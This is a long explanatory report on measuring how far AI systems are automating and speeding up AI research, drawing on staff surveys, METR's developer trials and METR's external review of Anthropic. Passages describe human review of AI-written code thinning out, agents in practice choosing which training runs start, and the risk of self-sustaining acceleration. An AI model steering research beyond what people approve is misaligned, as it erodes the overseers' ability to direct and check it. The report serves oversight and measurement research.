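Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics of automation in March 2026, before most of the figures above existed. They recommend using several together because none is a perfect measure. Some would measure how far a laboratory has replaced human labour, and others would show more directly whether people still choose what to research.

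The capital share is the percentage of a laboratory's AI research spending that goes on computing. A rising share could mean that the laboratory is buying machine labour instead of hiring people, or that it has built a bigger cluster. If a laboratory spends $200 million on researchers and $600 million on computing, its capital share is 75%. Tripling the computing budget to train a larger model would raise the share to 90% without automating anything. A high share also doesn't show that AI systems lead the research, because ten people could make every important choice at a laboratory that spends 99% of its budget on computing.

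Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how companies divide computing power among research activities. Automation could shift it towards running models for internal use. Anthropic has published a little of this information. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic can evidently separate the computing power for AI-driven research from the rest, but these percentages don't show how large that part is.

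Headcount is easy to collect but may be a misleading measure of automation for some time. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive. A laboratory might therefore hire more researchers as it automates. Anthropic's recent hiring partly fits this. The company kept expanding its technical teams, but beginners fell from 27% of its technical hires to 9% between January 2025 and June 2026, and it now puts more emphasis on independence and decision-making ability. Anthropic cautions that it was growing fast and reorganising at the same time, so AI may not be the only cause.

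#### Where researchers' time goes

How researchers spend their time would be more revealing. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. Some categories would cover primary research, such as writing code, forming hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting data. Others would cover work with AI, including giving instructions, reviewing output and debugging an agent's mistakes. The laboratory would report the average and median percentage of time in each category and track both over the months. A large shift from primary research to work with AI would be strong evidence of automation.

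Such data could distinguish between laboratories that have the same score on Anthropic's index. For example, AI might lead 26% of the work in each of two laboratories and free ten hours of each researcher's week. In one, researchers spend those hours forming hypotheses and designing experiments, so people are probably directing more of the research than before. In the other, they spend the hours approving finished work, and they also spend less time designing experiments than they used to. That would suggest that agents are taking over the design, though it could also mean that reviewing leaves researchers too little time to think.

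The method has gaps. The software can't record someone thinking about a problem on the way home, when many research decisions happen. It also counts an hour of checking for subtle errors the same as an hour of coding, though the checking may be more tiring. Employees may divide their time differently because the company changed its priorities. They may also object to an AI system monitoring their screens.

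#### Who makes the large decisions

The most direct way to measure how much AI systems lead research is to survey how they contribute to high-stakes decisions, such as launching or scaling up a training run, dividing computing power between teams, or deploying a model. Chan and colleagues propose adding this survey to the forms that people already complete when they approve such decisions. Staff would report whether an AI system had analysed data, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the outcome, generated the initial options, or made a recommendation that people adopted without much change. They would also rate how crucial the AI's contribution was and describe how people had overseen the system.

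An agent that generates the options may influence a decision even when a researcher makes the final choice. Suppose an agent proposes three of the hundreds of experiments a team could run, and a researcher picks one. The researcher formally made the decision, but the agent had already ruled out all but three experiments. Neither a token count nor an AL4 rating would show this, but the survey covers it directly.

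The answers would be subjective, and the survey wouldn't show whether the decisions were any good. Companies would also be reluctant to publish their answers, which could expose strategy. That reluctance matters because, as Toner and colleagues observe, information about research automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect this kind of information confidentially and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry.

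They also recommend a much simpler measure, a regularly updated list of the actions AI systems may take and how much human approval each one needs. A laboratory might let an agent restart a failed training run but require a person's permission to start a new one. Successive versions of the list would show when that rule changed, without anyone having to estimate how much an agent had contributed. The list couldn't show how carefully people consider the requests that reach them, but records of how long they spend on each request could. If researchers usually approve new training runs within a few seconds, the agents are in practice deciding which ones to start.

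## Surveys and controlled trials of researcher productivity

Estimating the uplift from AI requires knowing how long the same research would have taken without it, which a laboratory's logs of agent hours don't show. Researchers can be asked to estimate this, or they can be timed while doing part of their work without AI. Their own estimates of uplift have mostly been much higher than any measured in trials.

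### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much more they get done with AI.

| Date | Respondents | AI | Self-reported output, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 132 engineers | Claude models of the time | 1.5x |
| February 2026 | Fewer than 20 staff | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2x (median) |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | Claude Mythos Preview | About 4x (median) |
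| October 2026 | Informal Slack polls | Most capable internal model | About 12x (average) |

The 2025 figure comes from O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, the February one from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and the October one from The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The polls reached different groups, so they don't form a controlled series.

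In the March poll, Anthropic asked staff to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower than 4x, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR has found that developers can overestimate their gains. It still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI. Todd is more sceptical, because the heaviest users of AI were the most likely to respond, and reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates the real gain in labour productivity at about 1.6x.

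METR gave the 12x figure very little weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) gives two reasons: staff had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Staff probably overestimate by a larger factor as agents improve, because they use better agents for more work that they would never have done by hand. The sixfold increase between February and October is therefore probably overstated too. It would be accurate if staff had overestimated by the same factor in both months.

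### Speed and value

METR (2026) tried to separate these effects in a survey of 349 technical workers, including researchers, software engineers, academics and company founders. Respondents estimated how much faster AI made their tasks and, in three different ways, how much more valuable their work had become. One measure of value was how many copies of the respondent, without AI, a team would need as a replacement. The median answer was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value.

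The speed-up a researcher reports can differ greatly from the increase in the value of her work. Suppose her usual weekly work takes 40 hours by hand and 20 hours with an agent. She spends the 20 hours saved on interactive dashboards that would have taken 200 hours to build by hand. Without AI, her week's work would have taken 240 hours, so she can truthfully report a speed-up of 6x. But she would never have spent 200 hours on dashboards. If they are as useful as another 20 hours of her usual work with the agent, her week is twice as valuable as before. If she built them mainly because it was easy, the gain is smaller.

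Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of software errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic lists this among the work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The fixes were evidently useful, but nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

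The wording of Anthropic's March poll should have excluded such work, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys still think about how long the tasks they did with AI would have taken by hand, which inflates their answers.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public work that METR could check, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. METR advises AI companies to ask about value, and to ask managers or productivity researchers rather than the employees themselves.

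### What researchers would give up

In its November 2026 report, OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports 101 respondents.

Researchers can answer a trade-off question by choosing which of two situations they would prefer, whereas estimating a speed-up requires them to imagine doing each task by hand. The trade-off also measures the value of agents in resources that the team already knows how to use. It should discount work of little value, such as making dashboards, because few people would give up colleagues to keep doing it.

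The headcount answer gives a rough estimate of uplift. If 60 people with agents are as useful as 100 without them, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without (1/0.6). That is within the range of METR's value answers and far below 4x. The answer about computing power is harder to convert into an uplift estimate, because a team that loses 30% of its computing power can drop its least promising experiments first and may lose much less than 30% of its results.

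Another OpenAI survey seems to suggest a larger gain. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Nearly all of them therefore valued the model above a whole engineer, whereas in the headcount example agents replace 40 people for the 60 who remain, or two thirds of a colleague each. The answers may still be compatible, since an engineer needs supervision and may contribute less than the average member of a research team.

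OpenAI's question was hypothetical, and three months is short enough for a team to postpone work that needs more people or computing power. METR asked its respondents a similar question, and the median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because some people offered more than their entire estimated salary, and because employers receive most of the value of faster work. OpenAI's question partly avoids the second problem, since the team itself would feel the loss. METR suggests that future surveys could take away some respondents' AI access for a month, so that answers have real consequences.

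### METR's 2025 trial

METR's first randomised trial ran from February to June 2025. Its measurement of AI's effect is now out of date, but it is still an unusually direct test of how well people judge how much AI speeds up their work. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the method. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large jobs into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked. For tasks where AI was allowed, they also estimated how much time it had saved.

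Random assignment matters because people normally use AI on tasks where they expect it to help. Without it, a comparison of tasks done with and without AI would partly reflect differences between the tasks.

The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts had predicted even larger reductions, 39% for economists and 38% for machine-learning experts, according to the study's abstract as reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

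The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR examined 20 features of the study that might explain the slowdown, such as the size of the projects and their quality standards. The developers knew their code very well, so they probably had less to gain from AI than newcomers would. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that other controlled experiments had found AI made developers 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks.

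The gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured is the more lasting result, because it doesn't depend on whether AI helped or hurt. But it comes from only sixteen developers with moderate experience of AI, and people who have worked with agents for a year may be better judges. METR's later survey gives some reason to doubt that, because its respondents recalled a 1.3x gain in value for March 2025, when the trial was under way. They were different people answering a different question, but their estimates were closer to the developers' mistaken beliefs than to the measured result.

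### Why the follow-up trial gave unclear results

METR began a second trial with newer AI tools in August 2025 (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the original trial and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect.

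METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. The main problem was that more developers than before refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers. The trial therefore tended to miss the people who expected AI to help them most.

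Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours each with it. AI would halve the total time, from 72 hours to 36. But if the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, METR will measure no effect. METR says only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have been affected, which limits the bias, but its estimates of AI's effect are still probably too low.

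Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the longest, the completed ones would make work without AI look faster than it is. Task times were hard to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

The refusals are a kind of answer to a trade-off question, since developers turned down paid work to avoid giving up AI. But they don't prove that AI made those developers much faster, because people may prefer a tool that makes work less tiring. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers in the first trial liked the tools and believed they were saving time, even though they weren't.

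METR is considering several new designs. It could pay more for shorter and more intensive trials, or give everyone fixed tasks, which developers can't withhold but which may not resemble their usual work. It could also assign each person to use AI for all their tasks or for none. That would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more people might refuse to join, and differences between individuals would make an effect harder to detect.

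METR also estimated time savings from records of agent sessions in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), with estimates ranging from 1.5x to 13x for seven of its technical staff. The estimates cover only tasks that people chose to do with AI, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on uplift.

### More code and less human review

A study by He and colleagues used records from before and after developers adopted AI, so nobody had to give it up. In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague usually reviews before the company accepts it. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

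Developers who adopted AI early had already been much more productive than their colleagues. He et al. therefore compared each developer's monthly output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. It reached 1.5x under the strictest controls for changes over time, and 2x only after about nine months of use. The company as a whole approached its goal in the tenth month.

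If developers need months to learn how to use AI well, a short trial will miss most of the gain. But much better models came out during the study, and the company's records don't show which model each developer used, so some of the apparent learning may be improvement in the models. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The added pull requests were larger and included more new features and bug fixes, so the higher count reflects real additional output. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. But the company gave its developers unlimited use of commercial AI tools, so He and colleagues treat the effects as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

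Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and within months automated reviews covered more of the code than human reviews did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers later reversed or repaired changes at the same rate as before, which is reassuring, though that rate only includes problems that somebody noticed.

Code review at AI developers shows a similar but more uneven pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. For pull requests that did show a trace, the share was lower by a median of about eight percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably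 people who run many agents at once, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

### From faster tasks to faster projects

Even a perfectly measured speed-up on coding tasks wouldn't show how much faster a research project goes, because the other work takes as long as before. In the earlier example of Amdahl's law, making 60% of the work ten times faster made the whole project only about 2.2 times as fast. Making 80% of the work ten times faster would make the project about 3.6 times as fast, since $1/(0.2 + 0.08) \approx 3.6$. Extending the tenfold speed-up from 60% to 80% of the work therefore helps more than making the original 60% instantaneous, which would make the project only 2.5 times as fast.

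The law is also a check on the speed-ups that staff report. A researcher can be four times as fast on a fixed set of projects only if AI speeds up at least 75% of the work, and twelve times as fast only if it speeds up at least 92%. Those minimums assume that the AI's part takes no time and needs no extra review. If an agent speeds up 60 hours of a 100-hour project tenfold but adds 10 hours of checking, the overall speed-up falls from 2.2x to about 1.8x.

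Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but when coding gets faster, they also write code they would previously have skipped. In a July note on Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person, Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If each project needed a fixed amount of code for every hour of other work, faster coding could at most double the amount of code, because the other work would then take up all of researchers' time. An eightfold increase means that researchers are either writing code they would once have skipped or using more lines for the same purpose.

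Kwa, who works at METR but stresses that some of his colleagues disagree, uses a standard economic formula that allows people to change their mix of work. If researchers once spent a fraction $\beta$ of their time coding and now produce $M$ times as much code, their uplift is

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

or $\sqrt{8}$, about 2.8, when $\beta$ is one half. He lowers this to about 2.5 because AI probably speeds up important code less than routine code.

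The extra lines may also overstate the increase in useful code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code is longer by that factor, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate of uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

Kwa's method also assumes that researchers spend their time sensibly, so any extra code they choose to write must be worth writing. He acknowledges that this is somewhat dubious. People at METR have used AI to build a web page for watching long agent runs and to redo all of a project's statistics for a single check, neither of which they would have bothered to do by hand. Writing code with AI can also be fun, and people may do more of it for that reason alone.

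The effect on a whole laboratory is smaller still, because research also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of AI research grows with the 0.55th power of labour productivity when computing power stays the same. An uplift of 2.8x per researcher would then make research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take an uplift of 3.5x. If the uplift for Anthropic's staff had really risen eightfold, from 1.5x in late 2025 to 12x in October 2026, research would have become about 3.1 times as fast under this formula, whereas METR estimates that the company's pace roughly doubled. The formula is a guess, and gains in research may take months to show up in finished models, but the comparison is another reason to think 12x is too high.

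## Outside reviews of whether research has sped up

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled comes from an outside review. In such a review, people from another organisation examine a laboratory's evidence, including some it keeps secret, and reach their own conclusions. In May 2026, METR published a critique of an argument Anthropic made about automated research. In November, it published its own measurement of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving.

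### The February risk report

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 dealt partly with the danger that a model might automate research. If AI greatly speeds up AI development, extreme and risky capabilities could appear very suddenly. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* rates the main claims separately:

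| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Does METR agree with the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of the work needed for AI research | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
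| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

The first claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because most of the company's tests of autonomous work were saturated. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey could not distinguish staff who put the chance at 45%, which would be a good reason for alarm, from staff who put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people give any percentage.

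Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either forecast an easier or different threshold, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR thought an accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer.

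Questioning only the people who gave high answers can bias the result. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, and might have raised their estimates if anyone had questioned them. METR rated this a minor issue because it saw no sign of strong pressure on the five in the summaries it read.

METR had a similar complaint about the wording. The survey's title named ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and its first line said that staff's answers would help to rule that level in or out. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". After its own trial of developer productivity, METR also doubted that staff could judge such capabilities accurately, especially the upper limits of a model they had hardly used.

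Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, assuming that a model would automate it before, say, dangerous work in cybersecurity. METR thought this assumption was probably correct, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of how AI and human experts perform in each field.

METR's most important objection was to the second claim. It argued that a model that can't fully automate AI research might still speed it up dramatically, for example by doing all the engineering, running all the experiments and analysing the results while people choose the direction. By Amdahl's law, if people kept a third of the work and AI did the rest almost instantly, the research would go about three times as fast, given enough computing power. Anthropic's survey asked about replacing a researcher, so it could have missed such a speedup completely.

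METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely for reasons that weren't in Anthropic's report. It cited its own evaluations of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field since its release. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. Months of public use without such reports are reassuring about Opus 4.6, but a developer doesn't have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model. The report's conclusion could therefore be right even though its method was too weak to rely on for the next model.

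As far as is known, Anthropic responded only about the fifth respondent, telling METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, and published a second version of its review that assumed this correction and dropped two objections, one significant and one minor. Both versions criticized the question's answer options and the step from "no full automation" to "low risk".

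### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In May, METR recommended that Anthropic report earlier signs of acceleration, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs. It saw data of this kind later in the year. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October.

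*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's description of the information it received. This included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount, spending on agents over time, and historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. METR also held about fifteen interviews. METR believed that the two Anthropic staff who worked with it most closely were the company's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration.

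The review had some gaps. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it depended on Anthropic's scores for them. Partway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

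### How METR arrived at 1.9x

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, known as AECI. It compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{index points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{index points gained per year before}}$$

For example, if the index had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9x, which is METR's central estimate. At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in almost two.

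The estimate depends on models the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. For unreleased models, METR used the date when most Anthropic employees got access.

Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7x in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a document describing that model's abilities and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer unreleased models. From released models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. The newer models make a lasting change more plausible.

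Accounts of the assessment quote several ranges, which describe different things:

| Range | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.5x to 2.8x | The 95% confidence interval around 1.9x, which allows only for uncertainty in each model's score |
| 1.1x to 2.9x | The estimates METR got when it changed its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed |
| 1.3x to 3x | True values that would not surprise METR, considering all the evidence it saw |

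The benchmark evidence is weaker than its confidence interval suggests. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so benchmark scores alone can't rule out an acceleration as small as 1.1x. METR also based its overall judgement of about 2x on interviews and on internal data that it can't publish. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project accepted that judgement.

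METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder as the easy improvements run out and because progress depends heavily on more computing power. Todd had concluded earlier in the year that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. METR's conclusion is slightly more credible because its team didn't set out expecting it.

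### Whether the earlier rate was unusually slow

Acceleration is the ratio of the recent rate to the earlier one, so an error in the earlier rate matters as much as an error in the recent one. In the example above, if 10 points a year reflected a run of weak results and Anthropic's normal rate was 13, the acceleration would be about 1.5x. METR lists this possibility among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

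When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. If the first explanation is right, Anthropic's earlier progress was probably faster than the index shows and the 1.9x is too high.

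The spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may also have contributed. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, including its own index and METR's time horizon. Two separate trends fit the data best on those three measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025 and includes models of both kinds. Part of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from reasoning models replacing the others, whether or not AI was helping with the research.

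But this can't easily explain a change in October 2025, because OpenAI had released o1, an early reasoning model, almost a year earlier. It is more useful as a warning that a new training method can speed up progress by as much as METR measured.

### Computing power, hiring and AI's contribution

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Compute may still have been important. Suppose a laboratory triples its training compute every year and each tripling adds five points to the index. Compute then adds the same five points every year, so it can't explain why the total yearly gain rises from 10 points to 19. For compute to explain that rise, the laboratory would have had to start increasing it much faster. METR had the figures it needed to check whether this happened, but readers of the public assessment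 can't repeat the check.

One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. It subjectively estimates AI's share at perhaps 80%. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up to credit to AI.

The interviews suggest that AI might have helped by letting researchers test more ideas. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. This could speed up the research even if the number of good ideas has not risen. Staff surveys also pointed to large gains, but METR found them hard to interpret.

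The estimates roughly agree with one from the previous section. If the acceleration is 1.9x and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa's estimate of a 2.8x uplift per researcher implied research about 1.8 times as fast, using Greenblatt's formula. The agreement is encouraging because Kwa started from the amount of code Anthropic's staff write, while METR started from the scores of Anthropic's models. But both calculations contain a guess, and Kwa works at METR, so the two estimates may not be fully independent.

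METR found that AI sped up the work mainly by assisting researchers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own. Researchers described early signs that such contributions might come soon. If METR's estimate is right, the pace of progress has changed substantially while people still direct the research, which is something like a milder form of the possibility METR raised in May. A laboratory's speed is therefore a poor guide to how far its AI systems have taken over the research.

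### Work that the index doesn't cover

METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks. The index consists of benchmarks, most of which a program can score, and the newest models score near the maximum on a growing number of them. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader and less clearly defined work. It also gives reasons its estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen again recently and cases where the index rose more slowly than the models' practical impact.

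Two weeks later, METR published new time horizons, along with results from testing models on tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. It asked the models to design new evaluations. Its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing evaluations is an important test because, as Wen and colleagues concluded, agents can now make rapid progress once someone gives them a good measure to improve. If models can't supply such measures, the research can go only as fast as people produce worthwhile targets. METR tested this ability at only one point in time, so the result doesn't show whether models are improving at it or how quickly.

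### Anthropic's 2x threshold

In September 2026, between METR's two main publications, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it saw no sustained 2x acceleration attributable to AI. According to thezvi, the card's own estimate is a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Anthropic's 2x threshold has conditions that METR's figure of about 2x does not, so the two do not necessarily conflict.

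One condition is that AI must have caused the doubling. If $A$ is the overall acceleration and AI caused a share $s$ of the increase, the acceleration due to AI is

$$1 + s(A-1)$$

With METR's central estimates, the part due to AI is $1 + 0.8 \times 0.9$, or 1.72x, which is below the 2x threshold. With an 80% share, the overall acceleration would have to be 2.25x for AI's part to reach 2x, and 2.25x is well inside METR's confidence interval. AI's part would be 1.4x at the bottom of the interval and about 2.4x at the top, so METR's results are compatible with Anthropic being below or above the threshold.

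The acceleration must also last. Suppose a company's models normally gain 10 points a year on the index, and one unusually good model adds an extra 8. Progress that year would be 1.8 times the normal rate, but it would return to 10 points the next year. Several models in a row have to stay on the steeper line before anyone can tell a lasting change from a one-time jump. Model 4 finished training in September or October, so Anthropic probably couldn't take it into account when it wrote the Opus 5.5 card. Both statements may therefore have been reasonable at the time.

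METR's findings are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, which METR read. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x.

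A figure of 1.97 is less than 2, but its uncertainty is much larger than 0.03. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The criticism seems justified, because a reader of the public version would have ruled out a possibility that Anthropic considered plausible.

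METR set out this criticism in a separate November document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but described this as her own reading, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her conclusion follows fairly naturally if the whole speed-up counts towards the threshold, but METR's central estimates fall short of it if only the part due to AI counts.

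A weakness of the threshold is that whether it has been met depends heavily on AI's share of the acceleration, which Anthropic's staff can't agree on. With an overall acceleration of 2.2x, AI's part would be 1.6x if its share were 50% and 2.2x if its share were 100%. A company could spend months debating AI's share while its models improved at more than twice the old rate. For an early warning, it would be safer to act on the overall acceleration unless good evidence showed that something other than AI had caused it.

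### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

If AI helps a laboratory build better models sooner, those models can help it build the next ones sooner still. Whether this process keeps going depends on how much of each gain it passes on. Suppose AI speeds up research by some amount, and the better models that result add a further speed-up $r$ times as large. Those gains in turn add $r^2$, and so on, for a total of

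$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

times the original gain, as long as $r$ is less than 1. With $r = 0.5$, the feedback doubles the original gain and then fades out. If $r$ is 1 or more, the gains never settle down, and the process is self-sustaining until something else limits it.

Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, and METR's estimate doesn't contradict them. A doubled pace could come from a large initial gain with weak feedback or a small one with strong feedback, and a single ratio isn't enough to tell which. Repeated measurements would help, because with strong feedback the acceleration should keep growing with each generation of models.

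METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and the computing power for training and experiments that might weaken the feedback over the next twelve months. It found no evidence of significant ones and concluded that there was a significant risk of faster acceleration. METR was not confident in this assessment, which it changed several times as it received more detailed information. thezvi uses what he calls a naive extrapolation to suggest that full automation may be less than a year away. That goes well beyond METR's evidence, which covers one year at one company and models that mostly assist people.

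Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outside researchers can't check the part of the assessment that matters most for forecasts.

### Redactions and the right to publish

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November assessment. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and say where those conclusions depended on redacted material. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

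McCandlish, the Anthropic founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat, he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The argument has some merit, since a competitor could benefit from knowing which part of training had improved most, even without learning how. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public during the assessment, and outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction served safety or the company's own interests.

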